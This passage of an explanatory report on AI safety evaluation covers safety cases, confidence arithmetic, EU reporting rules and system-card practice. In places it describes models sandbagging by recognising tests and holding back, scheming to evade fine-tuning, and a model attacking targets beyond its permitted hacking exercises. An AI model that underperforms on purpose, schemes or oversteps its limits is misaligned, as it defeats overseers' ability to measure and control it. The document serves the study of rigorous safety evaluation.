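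The judge might also favour models from its own company. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this test can't rule out favouritism. It also hasn't been shown that WildChat predicts real rates for other companies' models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT models, and Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic.

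### The value of a track record

Outsiders can hold a developer to the forecasts it publishes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) predicted 46.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies (99.9534% compliance). OpenAI expected the actual violation rate to be lower because the estimate ignored its other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000.

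In the same document, OpenAI concluded that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Extremist content, lies about tools and calculator hacking each became at least three times as common as in GPT-5.2, although extremist content stayed below 5 per 100,000. Because OpenAI set no numerical limit for "very significant", it is unclear whether these increases contradict its conclusion.

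With enough past forecasts, a developer could also work out how large a safety margin it needs. In the GPT-5.4 study, the real rate was more than double the forecast for 5 of 20 behaviours, and more than four times the forecast for one of those. A developer that forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 therefore has too little margin if it can tolerate only 20, and a better argument that its margin is large enough if it can tolerate 40. Twenty behaviours in one release are only a rough guide, since a single fault in the simulation can affect many of them at once.

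The record of forecasts is useful only if the developer commits to every forecast before seeing the outcome and publishes the misses as well as the successes. Even then it will have gaps, because if a simulation reveals a serious problem and the developer retrains the model, the original version never reaches users and nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

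## Stating assumptions and combining doubts in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, based on test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The results may include benchmark scores, an upper bound on a failure rate and a forecast from simulated conversations, none of which is itself a conclusion about risk. The British nuclear industry began using the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to aircraft, cars and health care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

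### One hacking test, written out

A safety case contains claims about the system or its surroundings, data that serve as evidence, and arguments, which are the steps that lead from evidence to a claim or from one claim to another. Most steps need a side-claim, which states the assumption that makes the step work. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that successfully tests its emergency shutdown procedure and concludes that the procedure would work in a real crisis. The side-claim is that the test represents real conditions.

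Anyone who accepts the evidence and all the side-claims has to accept the conclusion, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the false premise. For example, the invented developer whose model solved 60 of 200 hacking tasks, below an alert level of 50%, might argue as follows, with each claim building on the one before.

| Claim | Side-claim needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| The model solved 30% of the 200 tasks | The grader marked the runs correctly and the test software worked |
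| It would solve fewer than half of all similar tasks | The 200 tasks fairly represent the wider set, and the error bar allows for the choice of tasks |
| No likely attacker could get it to solve half | The testers drew out at least as much ability as attackers will |
| It can't carry out a serious attack of this kind | Any model that could would solve at least half of the tasks |
| Releasing it poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer has considered every serious kind of attack and can make the same argument for each |

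*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats the last three side-claims as core assumptions of capability testing and calls them adequate elicitation, proxy task validity and comprehensive threat modelling.

This developer needs failure on the proxy tasks to prove that a model is not dangerous, which works only if every model capable of the attack would do well on them. Success doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. Very hard tasks weaken the argument, because a model could fail them and still manage an attack by an easier route. Barrett and colleagues, in their checklist for people who write safety cases, describe a tester who replaces a task with an easier one because it is particularly difficult.

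### Reasons to doubt the argument

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, Astra's attacks on targets outside its hacking exercises would rebut a claim that the model always stays within its permitted targets. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's low score on CyberSecEval 2 was accurate, but it did not show that the model lacked the ability, because the model scored much higher with a better scaffold, a result Barnett and Thiergart cite.

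Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method its creators describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Under this method, a claim with an unresolved defeater (a specific reason for doubt) counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the conclusion. The system's developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a small remaining doubt after assessing its risk.

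That assessment may be impossible for new kinds of harm. For example, a developer can't test for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it might promise to watch for them after release. If it doubts whether its monitoring would notice them in time, it has to estimate the risk from attacks it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues found no good solution, but they suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand unforeseen harm.

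Developers who write their own safety cases also have a motive to overlook defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend a process like a trial, in which the developer argues for safety and others, including outsiders, try to find faults. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch.

### A duty to declare and justify

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Development would have to stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions.

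Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three core assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own. Such a model might find a kind of attack that no person had considered, or succeed by a route that doesn't require the skills being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions for developers who use tests of today's models to predict the next ones. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for a test to catch them. Google's alert thresholds depend on this assumption, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify it, because no method predicts whether the signs will come first or how far ahead.

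If they are right, a strict regulator would have to stop any project whose safety case relied on tests to rule out autonomous harm. Some would welcome that result, but the rule would also give developers a strong reason to present weak assumptions as justified, so its success would depend heavily on the reviewers' independence. A developer could also switch to a "control" argument, conceding that the model could do harm and relying on safeguards to prevent it. That argument would need its own list of assumptions.

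*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a more flexible version. Providers would supply evidence of a system's capabilities and limits, and organisations using the system would have to justify applying that evidence to their own setting. Assessors would decide how much evidence to require based on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. This avoids an automatic halt but leaves more to the assessors' judgement.

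Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability". That standard is harder to meet when an argument has several assumptions, because all of them must hold.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues quantified part of a published template for a cyber-misuse safety case. They examined the claim that, if a new kind of cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take its model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the developer shuts the model down within one day after that.

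Each of these three claims needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, which makes six components. The seventh is a side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay, and all seven have to hold.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident a developer must be in each component to be 95% confident in the whole, if its confidence p is the same in all seven. One method multiplies the confidences:

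p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27%

The other adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 99.29%

Both methods require about 99.3%, which allows one error in 140 such judgements. A complete safety case is much longer, and if it had 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

Multiplying confidences requires the components to be independent, but adding doubts does not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that the sum of doubts also applies to related claims, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as needing independence. The argument fails if any component is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the components' separate chances of being false. The sum of doubts therefore gives the lowest confidence that the component figures allow. Confidence is highest when the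 components are all true or all false together, as they would be if they depended on a single fact.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Sum of doubts (lowest possible) | Product (if independent) | All true or false together (highest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

Barrett and colleagues also tried less optimistic confidence figures of 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown, given the evidence for each. These multiply to 43%, and doubts about the side-claims reduced the result to about 20%. Adding the doubts together instead gave zero confidence. The same team and budget might support all three stages, so the stages would probably not be independent. If that made them tend to succeed or fail together, the product would be too low.

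Even 95% confidence in an argument may leave a large risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R:

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000, roughly 50 times the developer's figure. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

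### One false assumption behind several tests

In the shutdown example, every component has to hold. Developers also use several results to support the same claim, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program lacks a certain fault, and an automated analysis of its code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

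This calculation requires the two methods to fail independently, which Bloomfield and Rushby state as a side-claim in the argument. If they are only 90% confident in the side-claim, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. That figure is too low if the two methods merely overlap, because testing would still give 95% confidence. It is more reasonable if the false assumption would make both results worthless.

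AI tests can share an assumption of the second sort. Suppose a benchmark, an exercise with expert hackers and an outside study all find that a model can't carry out a serious attack. Each would leave 10% doubt if the model was doing its best, and their other errors are independent, so together they leave 0.1%. But there is also a 5% chance that the model recognised all three as tests and held back. In that case the results show nothing, and the developer returns to the doubt it had before testing, say 50%:

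remaining doubt = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

This is 26 times the doubt the developer would report if it overlooked the shared assumption. A fourth test of the same kind would reduce the doubt only to 2.5%, whereas evidence that halved the chance of the model holding back would reduce it to 1.3%. Other shared assumptions can have the same effect, such as the assumption that one judge model grades accurately in every test, or that one set of agent software draws out the model's full ability.

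Writing out the side-claims makes shared assumptions easier to spot, because the same assumption appears under several pieces of evidence. However, a safety case diagram doesn't show how strongly the pieces depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend modelling this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities and the links between them. They stress that people must build the network, because software can't derive the links from the argument.

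### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Safety engineers have argued about such calculations for years. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. In one case, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods averaged over many hazards, so strong evidence about most of them hid missing evidence about one.

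Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any method worked. Most proposals included only an example in which the method gave a plausible answer. Two had some empirical support, from an experiment on 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

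Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively, five had no clear opinion and one, who had used Bayesian networks, was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the evidence to a single number. At most two mentioned Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence, so the interviews are better evidence about numerical methods in general than about this one.

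Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after assessors have checked the logic and resolved the defeaters. Assessors with only 0.01% confidence in an argument's list of hazards would reject the argument before calculating anything. With 99.9% confidence in the list, their method gives 89.9% confidence in safety, and with 85% it gives 76.5%, so doubt about the list does lower the result. This answers the counterexamples if assessors notice the weak premise. The reply doesn't supply the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

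Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for long arguments and largely ignore how the parts relate. They now choose the calculation according to what the parts do. For the shutdown example, where each stage depends on the others, they consider the product "exactly the right method". For separate hazards, they take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

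Their other defence is that the numbers are for comparison. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield writes that the purpose is to explore assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". In the shutdown example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would increase the product by half, while raising revision from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. A developer can learn from this that detection needs work first, even if the figures are rough.

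Comparing two different arguments is riskier. If an argument has three stated components at 99% each, their product is 97%. If its writers add four assumptions they had left out, each at 98%, the product drops to 90%, although the system is no more dangerous than before. A regulator who preferred the higher figure would reward developers for leaving assumptions unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method let assessors raise the result for a more thorough argument, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective.

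The component figures are subjective too. To make them more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or policy analyst, to estimate probabilities over several rounds. The panel put the chance that models would scheme and get around fine-tuning at 19%, and the chances of seven other defeaters at between 62% and 73%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. But copies of one model share its systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. In an earlier trial, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions with known answers, but there are no known answers against which to check its estimates for defeaters.

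Describing risk in words can also cause misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also recall that, before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low while engineers had serious concerns about a seal. A developer can reduce both dangers by publishing its figures with the assumptions behind them and showing how the result changes when an assumption fails.

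### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, have a more basic complaint, which is that people mostly start safety cases for advanced AI once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. In other industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

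Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues started from. It gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but leaves out the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues supplied part of that argument by adding the stages and side-claims of the shutdown example. Feakins and colleagues warn that without such reasoning, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

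They propose identifying hazards early and recording what the developer did about each one during training, at release and afterwards. A case about biological weapons, for instance, would cover the choice of training data as well as the finished model's test scores. This would give reviewers more to examine, and some of it would not depend on whether the model behaved normally in tests. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect a wing, while AI developers usually have to train and test the model to find out what a change in the data has done. A case covering the model's whole life would therefore still depend on many of the same side-claims about testing.

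## What developers are asked to report and what they report

An outsider can check a developer's safety argument only if the developer explains how it ran its tests and what it assumed. For example, a score of 42% against a threshold of 50% could come from ten tasks or a hundred, and from a model with or without its safeguards. The European Union has rules for reporting this information, and governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed voluntary standards.

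### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, such as demanding information or recalling a model, began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

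The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to run their main evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

| Part | Meaning | Evidence a company might give |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, and no flaw in the method undermines them | Large enough samples, statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real difference), repeated runs under varied conditions, steps to keep test items out of training data |
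| External validity | Results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test | A description of the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Successful independent reproduction, or release of data and code to the EU's AI Office |

The evidence in the right-hand column is only a set of examples. The Code sets no minimum sample size and does not require error bars, so a company could report a result of 42% without either and argue that it had shown internal validity in some other way. The requirements for elicitation are stricter. Signatories must match the tools and software they expect in real use, and must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could.

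Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The company has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. It has to describe each relevant evaluation, including the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

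The company must update the report if any of the listed conditions comes about, so its assumptions have some practical effect. It must also update the report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests and therefore its case that the risks are acceptable. Evidence that a model had recognised a key test as a test could be one such development. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

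Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Five samples are likely to reveal only common faults. The chance of seeing at least one faulty item is 97% if half the items are faulty, as in τ-Bench Airline, but 41% if one in ten is faulty and 5% if one in a hundred is. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may have no reason to if the first five look fine.

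The public sees much less, because a company has to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also lets companies express a risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate", so even the full report may contain no probability of harm.

### Voluntary standards

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide for people who run automatically scored benchmarks. NIST released the guide as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more depth.

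Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives more specific guidance about error bars. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and explains what they should cover. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89% for performance on similar questions, which matches the Wilson method. It adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. But overlap is only a rough guide, because Miller's paired comparison can detect smaller differences.

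*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed of these standards, designed for benchmarks of chemical and biological skills. STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. One criterion requires an interval or another measure of uncertainty for partial credit, and also the number of runs for full credit. Others cover the number of items, agreement between graders, active safeguards, elicitation, and results under different test conditions.

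Under STREAM, developers should also report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party before testing. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a developer registers that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them. Registering this in advance makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret an unwelcome score.

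Even an example of good reporting can omit what an interval covers. In another of STREAM's examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a whole benchmark, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. A related example gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, twice the standard error (8.2/√10) is 5.2 points, which matches the half-width of the interval. The interval would then reflect only variation between runs on this fixed set of questions, and an interval that also covered similar questions would be wider.

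On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published its own recommendations. Ryan lists three priorities: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document their test settings, because small choices such as the order of answer options can change the results. According to Business Standard, it warns that an AI grader may rate a harmful answer as safe because the answer includes a warning.

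Anthropic counts a simulated conversation as a failure if the model responds inappropriately at any point, so the failure rate depends partly on the length of the conversations. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. A developer that uses this rule should therefore report the number of turns.

Other proposals concern the circumstances of a test. McCaslin and colleagues describe "audit cards", which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025 to record details such as the testers' computing resources, their access to data and any independent review of their work. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state whether they designed a test to draw out a capability, check a safeguard or compare models. The purpose matters because a fair comparison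 needs equivalent conditions for every model, while a test of maximum ability needs the best conditions for each one.

### What the companies' reports contain

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to check. At least one report gave some of the required information for 16 of the 23, and at least one gave all of it for eight.

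Reports on individual tests had more gaps. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google met 5 of 19 for its own. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but Google was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it and the only one to leave out human experts' scores.

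OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct option, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, but readers had no way to know that this format might hide an improvement.

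Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken the harder format of the virology test. A modest gain over the previous model looks more serious once readers know it puts the new model level with experts.

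None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have led to a different conclusion. One test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report was private, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. It had only 33 questions, and on a test of that size a 95% interval extends about 17 percentage points either side of a score of 50%.

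Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM and accept that others might score the reports differently. Three reports from one season are also weak evidence of current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

More detail does not ensure that the evidence supports the conclusion. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. A 2026 critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argued that Anthropic's "very low" estimate of alignment risk relied on measures of doubtful validity and on very similar AI judges, although the company's own findings cast doubt on some of this evidence. The critique did not conclude that the model is unsafe.

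Some developers disclose weaknesses in their own results. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 commentary by thezvi, notes that Anthropic admitted it had failed to draw out the model's full ability in one test of sabotage skills, badly enough to undermine confidence in the result. Anthropic also checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance and refusals. The sample mixed several versions of the model, two of them only partly trained, so only some of the transcripts came from the version released to the public.

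System cards from the second half of 2026 are similarly mixed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the counts from its coding simulation, so readers can calculate an interval. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes trials in which teams of experts used the model to work on difficult scientific scenarios. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare-earth metals.

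For participants like these, the Wilson intervals are 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because teammates share the same experience and may answer similarly. The figures are also based on what participants believed they could have done alone, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no access to the model.

Anthropic reported limits on what the model could do. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model judged novelty poorly. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. The blogger agrees, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have met the threshold. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in all three reports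 from 2025.

### "42%, below our 50% threshold" in full

The invented developer from the earlier sections could report its hacking test much more fully. Suppose that its 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, with the correlation assumed before, and that it has also checked its grader and tested the model with a smaller computing budget. Its statement might read:

> The company tested the 3 November build of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, on 100 hacking tasks in 20 families, each based on one kind of software flaw. The model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 42% of the 500 attempts and at least once on 64 of the tasks. Before the test, the company had set its alert level at 50% success on single attempts. A program marked the attempts. Security engineers re-marked a random 50 of its passes and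 100 of its failures, and found one false pass and five missed successes. Correcting for these errors gives a success rate of 44%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 55% for similar tasks. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks, variation between attempts and the grader's errors, but not for kinds of flaw that the test left out. The uncorrected success rate rose from 35% to 42% when the company gave the model ten times as many tokens, and it had not levelled off, so the result probably understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. It probably overstates success against a defended network, because nobody defended the test systems. The company cannot conclude that the model is below the alert level. It would do so if a larger test gave an interval entirely below 50% and extra tokens no longer raised the score. It would treat the model as above the level if any team, inside or outside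 the company, achieved a corrected success rate of 50% on these tasks.

The correction for the grader's errors uses the share of wrong marks among the passes and among the failures:

corrected rate = 0.42 × (1 − 1/50) + 0.58 × 5/100 ≈ 0.44

The grader's errors among the failures matter more here because failures are more common and the grader made more mistakes on them. The interval also includes the uncertainty from re-marking only small samples.

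The full statement leads to the opposite conclusion from the short one. The interval extends above the alert level, and the effect of a larger computing budget adds to the doubt. A tenfold increase in tokens added 7 points, and if another added the same, the corrected rate would be about 51%. The model also solved 64 tasks at least once, which would put it above 50% if the alert level applied to attackers who can try five times, so the company has to say how many attempts its alert level assumes.

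A signatory to the EU Code could use much of this statement in its Model Report. The last paragraph would also need to cover conditions that could arise after release, such as better agent software or the theft of the model's weights, because the Code calls for these as well as for results that would have changed the decision.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers can meet many of their criteria with a few sentences about facts that a careful tester already has. This is true of the model version, the number of runs and the computing budget. A comparison with human experts takes much more work. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours of testing, which could cost $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM lets developers omit the comparison if they explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

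Checking a grader takes less work. Re-marking 150 attempts would take 20 hours at eight minutes per answer, the pace in another of STREAM's examples, although the records of hacking agents would probably take longer to read. Such work is a modest expense for a company that trains frontier models, but time before a release is harder to find, so STREAM asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to interpret the results.

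The second objection is that a detailed report could help attackers. Methods for getting past safeguards and test questions about weapons can be dangerous, and publishing any test questions risks contamination. But the number of tasks, the interval and the grader's error rate reveal nothing an attacker could use. For the dangerous details, ISED suggests different versions of the report for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the withheld details to an independent third party, which then vouches for them in the published report.

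The value of such assurances depends on the third party's access and freedom to speak. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described repeated disputes over information that companies regard as trade secrets but evaluators need in order to judge a risk. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings, but METR may publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An assurance from an evaluator in METR's position therefore deserves more weight than one from an evaluator in SecureBio's.

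False precision is the hardest problem to solve. An interval of 33% to 55% leaves out the effects of better tools, kinds of attack missing from the test, and a model performing below its ability, even though it looks like a complete account of the uncertainty. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Nobody has a reliable way to include most of these in an interval.

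Leaving out the interval would make this worse, since 42% alone looks even more precise. A developer can instead state next to the interval what it covers, and list the other doubts in words, saying whether each one probably raises or lowers the score. A high STREAM score could mislead in a similar way. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could earn full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

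## How uncertainty enters the decision that a risk is tolerable

A well-reported test result gives a range of plausible values, while the limit on tolerable risk is usually a single number. A developer needs a rule for comparing the two, and a different rule can reverse the decision. The rule also determines whether the burden of proof falls on the developer that wants to release the model or on the people who want to restrict it.

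### Comparing a range with a limit

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model succeeded in 42% of its attempts at hacking tasks, and the developer's alert level is 50%. The upper end of the 95% interval is 45% if the claim covers only the tested tasks, just under 50% if it also covers similar, independent tasks, and 54% if the tasks come in families of related tasks.

The simplest rule compares the best estimate with the limit. Since 42% is below 50%, the model passes under all three claims. This rule puts the burden of proof on neither side and gives a poor test as much weight as a good one. A model with a true success rate of 55% has a 13% chance of scoring below 50% on 100 independent tasks tried once each, and a 26% chance on ten such tasks.

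A stricter rule compares the upper end of the interval with the limit. The developer then has to show that the model is below the limit, and a larger test helps because it narrows the interval. The opposite rule restricts a model only if the lower end is above the limit, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. A score of 55% with a standard error of 5.9 points would pass under that rule because its interval starts at 43%. A developer could also make passing easier by running a smaller test, which widens the interval.

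A developer can allow for errors the interval doesn't cover, such as weak elicitation, by adding a safety margin to the result or subtracting one from the limit. With a ten-point margin, even the best estimate exceeds the limit, at 52%.

| What the 42% describes | Best estimate | Upper end | Upper end plus ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 42%, passes | 45%, passes | 55%, fails |
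| Similar, independent tasks | 42%, passes | Just under 50%, passes | 60%, fails |
| Similar tasks in families | 42%, passes | 54%, fails | 64%, fails |

The size of the margin is a judgement, but evidence can inform it. In the fuller version of the example, a tenfold increase in tokens added 7 points. If that trend continued, a ten-point margin would cover an attacker with about 27 times the developer's token budget. A score that stopped rising as the budget grew would justify a smaller margin, but running more tasks would not.

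### Weighing the two errors

A developer that uses the upper end still has to choose between a 95% interval and, say, an 80% one. That choice should depend on how bad each possible error is. Clearing a model that is above the limit could lead to a serious attack, while restricting one that is below it reduces the developer's sales and deprives people of a useful tool.

Let P be the chance that the true rate is above the limit, and suppose that wrongly clearing the model is R times as bad as wrongly restricting it. The expected cost of clearing it is then P × R, and the expected cost of restricting it is 1 − P. The developer should restrict the model when clearing it costs more:

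P × R > 1 − P, so P > 1/(1 + R)

If wrongly clearing the model is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Calculating P requires assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and that every success rate was equally plausible before the test (a flat prior). The probability distribution for the true rate is then a bell curve centred on 42%, with the standard error as its standard deviation.

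| Standard error | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% | Decision if R is 20 | Value of R at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | Practically zero | Clear | Many millions |
| 4.0 points | 2% | Clear | 42 |
| 5.9 points | 9% | Restrict | 10 |

For the same score and stakes, the developer should clear the model if the tasks are independent and restrict it if they fall into groups of related tasks.

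The other rules also imply a value of R, the number of times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one. Using the upper end of a 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher, which is the right cut-off if R is 39. Using the best estimate amounts to setting R at 1, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Few people would accept that when the danger is a serious cyberattack.

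The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose the developer had expected a rate of about 55% before the test, with a standard deviation of 10 points. For independent tasks, the chance of exceeding the limit would rise from 2.3% to about 4.8%, almost exactly the cut-off. Doubt about elicitation has a larger effect. If weak elicitation is expected to lower the measured rate by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate moves to 47% and its standard error grows to √(4.0² + 5²) = 6.4 points. The chance of exceeding the limit is then 32%, and the developer should restrict the model unless R is below about 2.

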